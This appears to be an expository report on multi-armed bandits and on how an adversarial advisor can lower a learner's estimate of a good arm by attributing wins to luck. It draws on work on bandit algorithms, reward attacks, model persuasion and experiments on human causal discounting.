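# Adversarial advice in multi-armed bandits and its effect on exploration

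## The learner, the arms and the advisor

A multi-armed bandit is a problem in which someone repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of options and can learn what reward an option gives only by choosing it. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a gambler facing a machine with several levers and unknown odds. Slivkins (2019) writes in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* that the original application was medical. A doctor wants to find out which treatment works without giving the worse one to many patients.

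Suppose a second party can talk to the gambler but cannot pull a lever. If that party wants the gambler to do badly, an obvious tactic is to call an early win luck. A gambler who believes this values the lever less, pulls it less often, and so may never collect the results that would have disproved the remark. This is plausible, but whether it happens depends on how the gambler learns, what the second party can see and do, and what "luck" means.

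### The problem and its yardstick

The basic version has $K$ options, called arms, and $T$ rounds. In each round $t$, the learner, who may be a person or an algorithm, chooses an arm $a_t$ and receives a reward between 0 and 1. Each arm $a$ has a fixed reward distribution with a mean $\mu(a)$ that the learner does not know, and each reward is drawn independently. The learner sees only the reward of the arm it chose, which Slivkins calls bandit feedback. An investor, by contrast, can also look up the prices of shares they did not buy.

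The standard measure of how badly a learner does is regret, the reward lost over all rounds compared with always choosing the best arm. With $\mu^*$ for the mean of the best arm,

$$R(T)=\mu^*\,T-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu(a_t).$$

The regret formula uses the true means of the arms, not the rewards the learner received, so neither a lucky streak on a bad arm nor anything an advisor says about the streak reduces regret. The average loss per round shrinks towards zero if regret grows more slowly than $T$, but stays constant if regret grows in proportion to $T$. To make it shrink, the learner has to explore, which means choosing an arm to learn more about it even though another arm currently looks better.

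Two arms are enough to follow the argument. A win gives a reward of 1 and a loss gives 0. The learner knows that the safe arm wins half the time, but not that the risky arm wins 60% of the time. The right policy is to choose the risky arm in every round. A learner that chooses the safe arm instead gives up 0.1 wins per round on average, or about 100 wins over 1,000 rounds. The gap is deliberately small, so the first few results are weak evidence of which arm is better.

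The learner starts with a uniform belief about the risky arm: every win rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. In the usual notation this is Beta(1, 1), a member of the family of Beta distributions. A Beta($\alpha$, $\beta$) belief has mean $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$ and grows narrower as the two numbers grow. The family is convenient because, as *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) sets out, updating by Bayes' rule comes down to counting: a win adds one to $\alpha$, a loss adds one to $\beta$. After $w$ wins and $l$ losses the belief is Beta($1+w$, $1+l$) and the estimate is

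$$\hat\theta=\frac{1+w}{2+w+l}.$$

So the estimate starts at 1/2. It is 2/3 after a single win, 1/3 after a single loss, and 7/12, or about 0.58, after six wins and four losses.

### Four learners

The learner also needs a rule for choosing an arm based on its belief. Four such rules recur in this report, and they respond very differently to the same unfavorable information.

A greedy learner always chooses the arm with the highest current estimate. Both arms in the example start at 1/2, so ties go to the risky arm; otherwise the learner might never try it. If the first trial is a loss, which happens 40% of the time, the risky arm's estimate falls to 1/3 and the learner switches to the safe arm. It never goes back, because the safe arm gives no information about the risky one. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, use nearly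 the same pair of arms to show why a greedy learner fails. One arm always gives a reward of 1/2, and the other gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. A learner that tries each arm once and then follows the averages gets a 0 from the better arm with probability 1/4, and from then on its regret grows in proportion to $T$.

Epsilon-greedy is a crude fix for this. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the learner makes the greedy choice, and with probability $\varepsilon$ it picks an arm at random. The learner therefore tries the risky arm in at least $\varepsilon/2$ of the rounds, however low that arm's estimate falls. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, this comes to about 50 trials in 1,000. But the learner keeps making random choices long after they are useful. Slivkins lets $\varepsilon$ shrink roughly as $t^{-1/3}$, and regret then grows roughly as $t^{2/3}$.

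UCB, short for upper confidence bound, adds a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's average and chooses the arm with the highest total:

$$U_t(a)=\hat\mu_t(a)+\sqrt{\frac{2\log t}{n_t(a)}}.$$

Here $\hat\mu_t(a)$ is the plain average of the rewards from arm $a$ so far, $n_t(a)$ is the number of times the learner has chosen it, and the logarithm is natural. Some texts, including Slivkins's, use $\log T$ instead of $\log t$, and *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis* (2025) notes that this does not change the order of the regret. However, with $\log t$ the bonus of a dropped arm keeps growing slowly and the learner eventually returns to it, whereas with $\log T$ the bonus stays fixed, and a learner that had switched to a safe arm with a fixed value of 1/2 would never return.

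In the version with $\log t$, the worst case is that every trial of the risky arm is a loss. The safe arm's rate is known, so it needs no bonus and its index stays at 1/2. A UCB learner would then try the risky arm in each of the first 27 rounds, switch to the safe arm in round 28, and return to the risky arm in round 30. Foster and Rakhlin report that, for any fixed set of arms, the regret of UCB grows only as the logarithm of $T$.

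Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, draws one plausible win rate for each arm from the learner's beliefs and chooses the arm with the highest draw. The probability of choosing an arm therefore equals the learner's probability that the arm is the best. Russo and colleagues give an example with three arms and the beliefs Beta(600, 400), Beta(400, 600) and Beta(4, 6). The second and third arms have the same mean, 0.4, but the learner has hardly tried the third. Thompson sampling chooses the three arms about 82%, 0% and 18% of the time. Epsilon-greedy would instead split its random choices evenly and waste trials on the second arm, which is almost certainly not the best.

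For the risky and the safe arm the differences show after a single result. These are the chances that each learner picks the risky arm next:

| Learner | After one win | After one loss |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0 |
| Epsilon-greedy | $1-\varepsilon/2$ | $\varepsilon/2$ |
| UCB | 1 | 1 |
| Thompson sampling | 3/4 | 1/4 |

### What an advisor can do

An advisor tells the learner something about the arms or their results but leaves the choice to the learner. The advice is adversarial if it is meant to make the learner choose worse arms or the arms the advisor prefers. For example, the advisor may want a learner that has just won on the risky arm to switch to the safe one.

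The advisor might misreport the reward, so that the arm pays 1 and the learner hears 0. To do this, the advisor must be able to intercept the reward before it reaches the learner, as in the reward-tampering attacks that computer scientists study. It is simpler to recommend the safe arm and leave the results alone. If the learner relies partly on other people's trials, such as product reviews or the records of earlier patients, the advisor can pass on the losses and withhold the wins, and everything the learner receives will still be true. The advisor can also use luck attribution, which means admitting that the learner won but explaining the win by a passing outside cause instead of the quality of the arm. For example, the advisor might say that the machine had just come back from repair, or that the patient would have recovered anyway.

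A learner that keeps its own log of results can catch an advisor's misreport by checking the log. Checking doesn't help when the advisor attributes a correctly logged result to luck, because the dispute is then over how much weight the result should get, which the learner can't determine from the entry itself.

The advisor claims that this win had a cause that will not recur, so it should count for less than a win. This goes beyond saying that chance played a part. Chance decides every draw from a 60% arm, and the Beta belief already allows for it, which is why one win raises the estimate to 2/3 and not to 1. In the running example, the draws are independent and the win rate is fixed, so no such cause exists and the comment is false every time. The learner does not know this. If it were certain of it, the comment would have no effect.

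A learner has some reason to listen to an advisor who calls an early success luck. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, imagines choosing an archer for a competition by letting each candidate shoot once. With enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bull's eye by accident and take the place of a good one. A hostile advisor can exploit the learner's reasonable caution about luck by giving the same warning an honest advisor would.

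### Two problems with similar names

In an adversarial bandit, an opponent sets the rewards themselves. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, treat this as one extreme case and independent draws from fixed distributions as the other. Ortega and Legg (2018), in *Modeling Friends and Foes*, built small examples in which a two-armed bandit places one reward behind one of its arms in every round, sometimes in reaction to the learner's strategy. Against the hostile versions, a learner that chose by coin toss for 1,000 rounds earned more than one that pulled each arm 500 times by a fixed rule. Both used the two arms about equally, but the coin tosses gave the bandit no pattern to exploit.

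Randomising does not have that effect on an advisor who speaks after seeing the result, because the advisor does not need to guess the choice. More fundamentally, the risky arm still wins 60% of the time under adversarial advice, and a learner that kept trying it and ignored the comments would find this out. An adversarial bandit may not have a stable win rate to discover.

In bandits with expert advice, several experts each recommend an arm in every round, and the learner tries to do nearly as well as the best expert. The experts can be people, models or rules of thumb, some good and some useless. They can also be hostile, but the set-up doesn't assume this. The textbooks by Seldin and Slivkins both have a section on "adversarial bandits with expert advice", where "adversarial" describes the rewards, not the experts.

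### What a threat model has to fix

Claims about what an adversary can achieve mean little without a threat model, which in computer security is a description of the attacker's position. For an advisor, the threat model must specify what the advisor can observe, what it can change, what its goal is, and what penalty it incurs for intervening.

Jun, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, give a complete description of an attacker who falsifies reward reports. The attacker sees the chosen arm and the true reward in every round but does not know the arms' means, and it can change the reward before the learner receives it. It wants the learner to choose a particular target arm in all but a vanishing share of the rounds, while keeping the summed size of its changes small. Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning*, describes the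 same elements more generally, using control theory. The learner's counts and averages are the state of the system, and the attacker steers it by adding $u_t$ to the reward. In Zhu's example, the attacker minimizes the sum of $u_t^2$ over all rounds, plus a penalty $\lambda$ for each round in which the learner picks an arm other than the target. Zhu also points out that the attacker's goal need not be the exact opposite of the learner's, since the target may be a middling arm that the attacker has reasons to promote.

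An advisor who attributes wins to luck fits the same scheme, except that its attack cost is harder to define. The advisor would see the chosen arm and the true result after each round, but could only comment on them, not alter or hide the result or choose the arm. Its aim would be to get the learner to choose the safe arm. The attack cost is harder to define because a sentence has no obvious size, unlike a change to a reward. One could count the comments, or the trust the advisor loses when the learner catches it misleading them, though that loss depends on the learner as much as on the advisor. The advisor's influence may also depend on whether it knows which rule the learner follows, because a comment that would stop a greedy learner from choosing the risky arm may have little effect on a learner that uses UCB.

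### The argument in four premises

The gambler's story from the beginning can now be put in order:

1. The learner accepts the explanation that its wins on the risky arm were luck.
2. Accepting it lowers the learner's estimate of that arm.
3. With a lower estimate, the learner tries the arm less.
4. With fewer trials, the learner does not collect the results that would correct the estimate.

If all four hold, the learner stays on the safe arm and loses a tenth of a win per round for as long as it plays.

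Each premise is plausible but can fail, for different reasons. A learner may reject the explanation because it distrusts the source or has seen too many wins. In the second premise, "lower" means lower than the estimate would have been without the comment, not necessarily lower than the safe arm's 1/2. A greedy learner whose estimate drops from 0.7 to 0.6 keeps playing the risky arm, while one whose estimate drops from 0.52 to 0.48 stops at once. Thompson sampling would play the risky arm a little less often in both cases. The last premise can fail because a learner that tries the risky arm less often may still try it sometimes. The premise also assumes bandit feedback. Foster and Rakhlin stress that the greedy rule fails because the learner sees only the reward of the arm it chose; if it saw every arm's reward in every round, the same rule would do well. A friend who keeps playing the risky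 arm and reports the results honestly could therefore undo the effect of the advisor's comment.

An unlucky first draw can bring about the last two premises without an advisor. This is one reason the relevant work is spread across several fields. Machine learning researchers study bandit algorithms and attacks on them. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) reviews several neighbouring literatures in economics, on people choosing between a safe arm they understand and a risky one they must learn about, people whose beliefs exclude the truth from the start, and platforms that withhold past results and issue recommendations instead. Philosophers of science have asked how a community of researchers can give up a sound method after a poor start, and psychologists have studied how people explain success and how they weigh advice.

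No standard model combines the learner, the arms and the advisor, and even "failure" has different meanings. Banihashem and colleagues use it to mean that all but a few of a long line of people, each choosing once, pick the bad arm, whereas Jun and colleagues follow one algorithm and count how often it picks the attacker's target. Findings about different premises may therefore concern different kinds of learner.

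## How calling a win luck lowers the estimate of an arm

A learner that accepts the advisor's explanation still has to work out how much credit to give the arm for a win. Bayes' rule settles this once the luck has a number. Suppose that an outside cause steps in on a fraction $c$ of the plays and always produces a win, while on the other plays the arm wins at its own rate $q$. The chance that a given win came from the arm is then

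$$P(\text{arm}\mid\text{win})=\frac{(1-c)\,q}{c+(1-c)\,q}.$$

In 100 plays with $c=0.3$ and $q=0.5$, the outside cause produces 30 wins. The arm determines the outcome of the other 70 plays, 35 of which are wins, so it produces 35 of the 65 wins, or about 54%. It also produces all 35 losses, because the outside cause never produces a loss. A learner that assumes this kind of luck therefore attributes every loss to the arm but gives it only about half the credit for a win.

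The credit also depends on the learner's current estimate of the arm. With $c$ still at 0.3, a win gets 65% of the credit if the learner rates the arm at 80%, but only 32% if it rates the arm at 20%. The same comment therefore reduces the credit more for an arm that has started badly.

### What one discounted win does

In the running example, the learner's estimate of the risky arm starts at 1/2 and rises to 2/3 after one win. If the learner believes that $c=0.3$, it assigns a 54% chance that the win came from the arm, in which case the estimate should be 2/3, and a 46% chance that the win is no evidence about the arm, in which case the estimate should stay at 1/2. The weighted average is 0.59, so the estimate rises 54% as much as it would if the learner were certain that the win came from the arm.

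This is how the credit enters a model that Dorfman, Bhui and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Inference About Good and Bad Outcomes*, developed for human learners. Dorfman, Tomov and colleagues, in *Causal Inference Gates Corticostriatal Learning* (2021), write its update rule as

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\alpha_t\,(r_t-\theta_t)\,\psi_t.$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the current estimate, $r_t$ is the result, and $\alpha_t$ is the learning rate, which sets how far the estimate moves towards each new result. The last factor, $\psi_t$, is the probability that no outside cause intervened. For the first win in the example, $\alpha_t$ is 1/3, the gap between result and estimate is 1/2, and $\psi_t$ is 0.54, so the estimate rises by their product, 0.09.

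The estimate still went up. Even a learner that gave the arm no credit for its first win would stay at 1/2, level with the safe arm. The discount can push the estimate below the safe arm's once losses arrive, because the learner counts losses in full. After one win and one loss, a learner that ignores the advisor has an estimate of 1/2, while one that believes $c=0.3$ has an estimate of 0.41.

### The error in the long run

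The risky arm really wins 60% of the time, with no outside help. A learner that wrongly believes $c=0.3$ will look for the value of $q$ that fits what it sees, which means solving $0.3+0.7q=0.6$. It settles on

$$q=\frac{0.6-0.3}{0.7}\approx 0.43,$$

and so ranks the risky arm below the safe one.

Playing the arm more often does not help this learner. The learner observes only the overall win rate, so it cannot distinguish an arm that wins 60% of the time unaided from one that would win 43% of the time unaided but gets outside help on 30% of the plays. More data only makes the learner surer of the wrong figure. If the learner keeps discounting every win, its estimate stays wrong even without the fourth premise of the argument, the shortage of trials.

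A person is unlikely to solve for $q$. A simpler learner might just count each lucky win as part of a win. Its discount weight $w$ is the fraction of a full success, from 0 to 1, that it counts after accepting that the success was partly luck. With six wins and four losses, a weight of 1/2 turns the belief Beta(7, 5) into Beta(4, 5), and the estimate drops from 0.58 to 0.44. If the learner applies the same weight to every win, its estimate of the risky arm approaches

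$$\frac{0.6\,w}{0.6\,w+0.4}.$$

At $w=0.5$ this is again about 0.43. It matches the Bayesian learner's estimate because the credit formula gives one half when $c=0.3$ and the estimate is 0.43. Each value of $c$ below 0.6 has a matching weight, $w=1-c/0.6$.

| Believed share of outside wins, $c$ | Matching discount weight, $w$ | Long-run estimate of the risky arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
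| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The ranking flips when $0.6w$ falls below 0.4, that is, when $w$ is less than 2/3. For this to happen, the learner must believe that the outside cause accounts for more than a fifth of the plays. This fairly mild belief is enough only because the two arms are close. Against a safe arm at 1/2, the threshold for an arm with win rate $p$ is $(1-p)/p$, so an arm that wins 90% of the time ranks below the safe arm only if the learner counts each win as less than a ninth of a win.

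The long-run figures assume that the discount never stops. If the advisor comments on only the first six wins, a learner that counts later wins in full can recover quickly. From Beta(4, 5), five more trials with the typical three wins and two losses bring the estimate back to 1/2, and further trials move it towards 0.6. In this case, having too few trials does keep the estimate low.

### Which kinds of luck matter

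So far the learner has compared estimates of the arms' own quality, but its goal is to win, whatever the cause. If it expects outside help to produce a win on 30% of its future plays of the risky arm, and estimates that the arm wins 43% of the time without help, it should expect to win $0.3+0.7\times0.43$, or about 60%, of the time and keep playing that arm. Attributing past wins to luck changes the choice only if the learner thinks the cause of that luck has ended. An advisor can easily claim this after two wins, but after two hundred it has to argue that a cause that kept recurring has only just stopped.

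To change which arm the learner prefers, the advisor must also attribute the luck to only one arm. A doctor comparing two treatments might hear that patients did well because the flu season was mild. If this applies equally to both treatments, it is no reason to prefer either. If the doctor hears instead that an unusually attentive nurse looked after the patients on the new treatment, only the estimate for that treatment falls. In the running example, a learner that applied $c=0.3$ to both arms would estimate the risky arm at 0.43 and the safe arm at 0.29. Giving all wins half weight would result in estimates of 0.43 and 0.33. Both estimates are wrong in each case, but the risky arm stays ahead, so the learner loses nothing by believing the advisor.

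Even an equal discount can change the ranking of arms when the learner has tried them unequally. For example, if one arm has 30 wins and 14 losses and another has 3 wins and 1 loss, a learner that starts from a uniform belief about each estimates them at 0.674 and 0.667. Counting every win at half weight lowers the estimates to 0.52 and 0.56. The less tried arm now ranks higher because the learner discounts the wins it has seen but not the even odds it started from. This effect fades as both records grow.

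"This arm is noisy" sounds much like "that was luck", but it has a different effect if the learner takes it to mean that wins and losses are equally unreliable. If the learner gives both half weight, six wins and four losses produce a Beta(4, 3) belief, with a mean of 0.57 instead of 0.58. The estimate still reaches 0.6 in the long run, but the belief stays wider, so learners that respond to uncertainty explore more. After a single loss, Thompson sampling would normally choose the risky arm with probability 1/4. If the learner counts that loss as half a loss, the probability rises to about 0.35. The same remark after a win lowers the probability from 0.75 to about 0.65, so an advisor trying to steer a learner away from a good arm would do better to say it only after wins.

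A learner might also assume the noise is a fair coin that decides 30% of the plays. It would then expect 15 wins in every 100 plays to come from the coin, and would estimate the arm's own rate as $(0.6-0.15)/0.7$, or about 0.64. Telling this learner that a good arm is noisy therefore makes it overestimate the arm.

The advice may be true. Suppose the risky machine came back from repair with a fault that handed out extra wins on 30% of its first 100 plays, and that its win rate without the fault is 0.43. The learner sees about 60 wins and 40 losses. Someone then fixes the fault, and the advisor explains that it caused the extra wins. A learner that accepts the explanation lowers its estimate to about 0.43 and correctly moves to the safe arm. The arithmetic is the same as before, so a fall in the estimate is not a sign that the advisor is hostile.

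Accepting a false warning loses far more wins here than ignoring a true one. A greedy learner that ignored the true warning would keep playing the risky arm, and typical results would lower its estimate to 1/2 after about 140 more rounds. At 0.07 wins per round, it would lose about 10 wins. A learner that accepts a false warning and never returns to the risky arm loses about 100 wins over 1,000 rounds.

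### People facing a real outside cause

In two experiments, with 80 and 255 participants, Dorfman and colleagues tested whether people discount wins in this way. According to the summary in the Association for Psychological Science's *New Research From Psychological Science*, online participants imagined that they were mining for gold and repeatedly chose between two mines, one of which might yield gold 70% of the time and the other 30%. Sometimes a bandit could make the result worse, and sometimes a tycoon could make it better. The tycoon is the outside cause in the credit formula, and the bandit is the equivalent for losses.

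If people assign credit as the formula implies, they should learn less from gold when a tycoon is present and less from rocks when a bandit is present. Dorfman and colleagues found both patterns in the same task. According to the Association for Psychological Science, participants learned less from a result when they believed the hidden agent had intervened, but they still learned something. This held whether or not they knew how often the agent intervened. The formula predicts such a partial discount for someone who suspects luck but is not sure of it.

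In a 2021 follow-up, 31 participants each made 120 choices in a brain scanner. Dorfman and colleagues told them that the agent would intervene on 30% of the trials, but not which ones, and asked them after each result to guess whether it had. The researchers then compared three models of the choices. One had separate learning rates for good and bad results in each setting and no beliefs about causes. The other two used the credit rule, either with the stated 30% or with each participant's own average guess about how often the agent had intervened. The model with participants' own guesses had a 0.82 probability of being the most common in the population, compared with 0.17 for the model with the stated figure and 0.001 for the model without causal beliefs.

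So there is good evidence that these participants discounted according to a belief about causes, and weaker evidence about where the figure for $c$ came from. A sample of 31 is too small to establish much about the gap between 0.82 and 0.17. If the result is right, though, an advisor who says "30% of that was luck" cannot assume that the learner will use 30%. The brain data fit the same account. Activity in the dorsal striatum followed the discounted gap between result and expectation, while activity in the ventral striatum followed the full gap.

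People can also accept that something else caused an outcome without discounting that outcome when they estimate an arm's value. Cohen, Nussenbaum and colleagues (2020), in *The rational use of causal inference to guide reinforcement learning*, gave a version of the task to 90 people aged 7 to 25. One mine produced gold 80% of the time and the other 20%. In separate blocks of 50 trials, a millionaire sometimes put gold in both mines, a robber sometimes replaced the gold in both with rocks, or a sheriff sometimes distributed gold and rocks at random. Each intervened on 30% of the trials, but participants were told only that this happened on a small number of trials.

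Participants of all ages understood the set-up. They tended to credit gold to the millionaire and blame the robber for rocks, and the younger ones attributed more results to hidden agents overall. But a model that ignores causes and treats every result alike best fitted the choices of children aged 7 to 12 (probability 0.98). Models with the credit rule fitted best for adolescents and adults. Adults discounted results in line with the beliefs they reported, while adolescents did so less closely. A child could thus agree that the millionaire had left the gold and still learn from it as if the mine had produced it. Similarly, a learner who agrees with an adversarial adviser that a win was luck may not have lowered its estimate of the arm.

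Cohen and colleagues caution that individuals within each age group differed, and that the children may have been less certain of their attributions or may have used them in ways that none of the models captured. The study excluded twelve more participants because they did not choose the better mine often enough, so the findings describe learners who did reasonably well at the task.

The hidden agents in these studies were real, and the researchers disclosed what the agents did, so discounting was the right response. In the millionaire's territory, the better mine yielded gold on about 86% of trials and the worse on about 43%. Subtracting 0.3 and dividing by 0.7, as the misled learner did above, gives 0.80 and 0.18, close to the mines' true rates of 80% and 20%. The millionaire also helped both mines equally, so even a mistaken discount would not have changed which mine looked better in the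 long run. The experiments demonstrate the mechanism, but nobody in them lied about a cause. *Disinformation elicits learning biases* comes closer to deception, with feedback from sources of varying credibility. Disinformation in that study strengthened people's tendency to learn more from good results than from bad ones.

### People prefer to blame luck for failures

That tendency works against an advisor who wants people to dismiss their wins as luck. In *Blaming luck, claiming skill*, Okamoto, Taylor and colleagues (2025) had 66 people play a touchscreen game in which they had 800 milliseconds to hit a cartoon mole. In some phases success depended on hitting near the centre of the mole, and in others it was random. The phases lasted 28 trials on average and changed without notice. After each hit, participants said which kind of phase they thought they were in.

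Participants answered correctly about 65% of the time. But the 51 in the main analysis were much more likely to answer "skill" after a success and more likely to answer "random" after a failure. The main reason seems to be that they overestimated their own aim. In the model that best fitted their answers, the zone they treated as a good hit reached almost twice as far from the centre as the real one. Someone who mistakes a poor hit for a good one will naturally attribute its failure to chance.

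This is the opposite of what the advisor needs. A learner that counted wins in full and losses at half weight would eventually estimate the risky arm at 0.75. To push that estimate below 1/2, the advisor would have to reduce the weight of each win to less than 1/3, compared with less than 2/3 for an unbiased learner. Okamoto and colleagues did not measure such weights, and their participants were judging their own hands, whereas a gambler has only picked a lever. But Cohen and colleagues saw a similar tendency in people choosing between mines, who attributed rocks to hidden agents more often than they did gold.

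Okamoto and colleagues also found that people who had just answered "random" were more likely to switch to "skill" after a success than after a failure. An advisor who has persuaded someone that one win was luck may therefore have to persuade them again after the next win.

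## When a learner accepts the luck explanation

The discounts worked out so far assume that the learner already believes the luck explanation. Without any evidence of an outside cause, the advisor can create that belief only by proposing a different interpretation of results they have both seen. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, developed a theory of this tactic, which they call model persuasion.

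### Adopting the reading that fits best

A model, in their sense, gives the probability of the observed results for each possible quality of the arm. The persuader cannot change the results, but it can propose a model. The listener, or receiver, compares the proposal with the default, which is the model it would otherwise have used, and adopts the proposal if it makes the results at least as probable:

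$$\int \pi_m(h\mid\theta)\,d\mu_0(\theta)\;\ge\;\int \pi_d(h\mid\theta)\,d\mu_0(\theta).$$

Here $h$ is the history of results, $\theta$ is the arm's win rate, and $\mu_0$ is the receiver's belief before any results. $\pi_m(h\mid\theta)$ is the probability of the history under the proposed model $m$ if the win rate is $\theta$, and $\pi_d$ is that probability under the default model. Each integral is a model's fit. After adopting a model, the receiver updates by Bayes' rule as if that model were certainly right.

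In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's main example, an investor considers an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. If the same success rate applies to all five, this history has a probability of 1.7%, and the investor should give the next company a 57% chance of success. A persuader who wants the investment claims that "this time is different" and that only the last three companies count. Under this model, the history has a probability of 8.3%, and the forecast rises to 80%. The investor adopts the second model, even though the first is true in the example.

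The same rule works for an advisor who wants to lower an estimate. Suppose the risky arm gives three wins and then three losses. With a constant win rate and a uniform prior, the probability of that sequence is

$$\int_0^1\theta^3(1-\theta)^3\,d\theta=\frac{1}{140}.$$

The advisor now says that the first three wins were luck and only the later pulls show what the arm is like. If the luck was bound to produce wins, the first three results have probability 1, and the whole sequence has probability

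$$\int_0^1(1-\theta)^3\,d\theta=\frac14.$$

The luck explanation fits 35 times better. A learner that accepts it updates as if it had seen only three losses, so its estimate drops from 0.5 to 0.2. The credit formula would give a higher estimate because it leaves the arm some credit for each win.

Most of the 35-to-1 advantage comes from the claim that the wins were certain. If the advisor says only that a fair coin decided the first three pulls, the fit is 1/32, which is 4.4 times better than the constant rate. If it says that the machine changed after the third pull, as in the entrepreneur example, the fit is 1/16. All three stories lead to an estimate of 0.2, so the advisor loses nothing by claiming that the wins were certain.

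Later trials do not refute the luck explanation. However many trials follow, the results fit better if the first three wins were certain than if each had a 60% chance, by a factor that settles near 4.6. But, as with any discount that stops being applied, its effect on the estimate shrinks with further trials. After 30 more pulls with 18 wins, the estimate is 0.54 with the luck explanation and 0.58 without it.

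### How far a story can move the estimate

A story that fits well cannot also change beliefs very much. Schwartzstein and Sunderam define movement as the largest factor by which the probability of any one state rises, and they prove that the best possible fit for a story is 1 divided by its movement. The luck reading makes a win rate of zero four times as plausible as it was under the uniform prior, so no story leading to the same belief can have a fit above 1/4. The story that all six results were bound to happen has a perfect fit of 1 and leaves the belief unchanged.

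However, the proposed explanation only has to fit better than the default, which fits badly whenever the results are very random. After three wins and three losses, the default has a fit of 1/140, so an explanation can shift the learner's estimate by a factor of up to 140. A learner willing to consider any explanation could come to believe that the risky arm wins less than once in 140 pulls, though the explanation would have to be an odd one in which only hopeless arms start with three wins and three losses. After a single win, the default has a fit of 1/2, and even the strangest explanation cannot lower the estimate below 1/4.

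A longer record does not necessarily protect the learner, because any particular long sequence is improbable. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that more data give the persuader more freedom if the receiver will consider many interpretations of the data, and less if the receiver accepts only the true one. A maintenance log that rules out a recent repair may therefore help the learner more than another hundred results.

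### The story came after the results

The advisor saw all six results before deciding which ones to call lucky. If the losses had come first, it would have picked the last three pulls instead. A learner can charge for this freedom by asking how probable the results were under all the luck stories the advisor might have told. Each of the six pulls is either lucky or not, which makes 64 possible markings. If a lucky pull always wins, the 56 markings that include a loss have probability zero. The other eight are as follows:

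| Wins marked as lucky | Number of markings | Probability of the results under each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/140 |
| 1 | 3 | 1/60 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/20 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/4 |

The probabilities of all 64 markings add up to 64/140, so their average is exactly 1/140. The luck family therefore fits exactly as well as the constant rate and no longer has an advantage. They tie because the record has as many wins as losses. With four wins and two losses, the luck family would fit about 1.5 times better than the constant rate, and with two wins and four losses, about 2.2 times worse.

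Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that receivers do not make this correction, and they point out that researchers often fail to make it when they test many hypotheses on the same data. In a variant they mention, receivers weight each story by its plausibility once they hear it. A learner in that variant rejects the luck explanation if it considers that explanation less than 1/35 as plausible as a constant rate. If one unit of weight is split equally among the 64 markings, each gets 1/64, which is below that threshold.

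The size of the correction depends on what else the advisor could have said. If the advisor's explanation is a recent repair, any lucky pulls must have come first, so the learner averages over only seven markings, from no lucky pulls to six. This smaller family still fits the results about 6.5 times better than the constant rate. The correction also doesn't remove a suspicion of luck that the learner already had. If the learner gave the constant rate and the full luck family even odds before the six results, it would still do so afterwards, and would estimate the arm's rate at 0.39.

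An advisor can avoid the charge of hindsight by offering explanations before the outcome is known. *Tailored Stories* (Aina, 2024) studies a persuader who supplies several models before the data arrive, without needing to know what the data will be. The receiver then adopts whichever model best fits the data. Suppose a learner thinks an arm is equally likely to be good or bad, and the advisor mentions two theories before the next pull. In both, good arms pay out half the time. In the first, bad arms always pay out early on, to draw players in, and in the second, bad arms never pay out. After a win, the learner adopts the first theory, which gave a win probability 3/4, compared with 1/4 under the second. After a loss, it adopts the second theory, which gave a loss probability 3/4, compared with 1/4 under the first. In either case, the learner's probability that the arm is good falls from 1/2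 to 1/3.

A learner that kept to one model could not lower its belief after both a win and a loss, because the beliefs after the two outcomes must average out to the original belief. The trick works only on a learner that switches models. A learner that gave both theories equal weight throughout would expect good and bad machines to be equally likely to pay out, so its belief would stay at 1/2. The claim that "any win is luck" is a milder version of the first theory. It leaves the belief at 1/2 after a win, but a loss still lowers it, so the belief can fall but never rise.

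Aina proves that with two possible qualities and two possible results, a persuader can lead a receiver with a 50-50 prior to any combination of beliefs about quality, one for each result. The persuader's power shrinks as the prior moves towards certainty, so a learner that knows nothing about an arm is the easiest to persuade.

### Advisors and investors in an experiment

Barron and Fries (2024), in *Narrative Persuasion*, tested whether people judge stories by how well they fit the data. Online participants played either a financial advisor or an investor. Each pair saw ten yearly results, success or failure, for an invented company whose success rate changed once, when it replaced its chief executive. The advisor sent the investor a message giving the year of the change, the earlier success rate and the current one. The investor then estimated the current rate, and a closer estimate gave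 a better chance of a bonus. One third of the advisors gained from a high estimate, one third from a low one and one third from an accurate one. The investors knew these proportions but not which type of advisor they had.

An advisor who says the change came just after a run of early successes makes those successes irrelevant to the forecast, much as calling them luck would. Calling them luck is harder in one respect, because the advisor must first convince the gambler that there was an outside cause, whereas the investors already knew that a change had taken place.

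In one version, with 360 participants, the advisors knew the true rates. In another, also with 360, they knew only what the investors knew. In both, investors gave higher estimates when their advisor wanted a high one than when their advisor wanted a low one. The second version is the better test of model persuasion because the advisors could offer only an interpretation. The effect there was a modest 4.8 percentage points, according to Barron and Fries (2025) in *Narrative Persuasion 3*, the registration of a follow-up experiment.

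To isolate the effect of fit, Barron and Fries had the participants from the second version play five more rounds. In these rounds, the investor also received a message from a robot and had to choose between the human's message and the robot's without knowing which was which. The robot always reported the true current rate. In four of the rounds, the rest of its story either fitted the data as well as possible or was random. Investors chose the human's story 7.8 percentage points less often when the robot's story fitted well than when it was random. The company's record and the robot's claim about the current rate were the same in both cases, so this is good evidence that the supporting story made the difference.

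In the remaining round the robot told the whole truth, and investors still preferred the human's story 49% of the time. A third of the human advisors were paid for accuracy and some of the others were also truthful, so 49% is not the rate at which investors fell for a lie.

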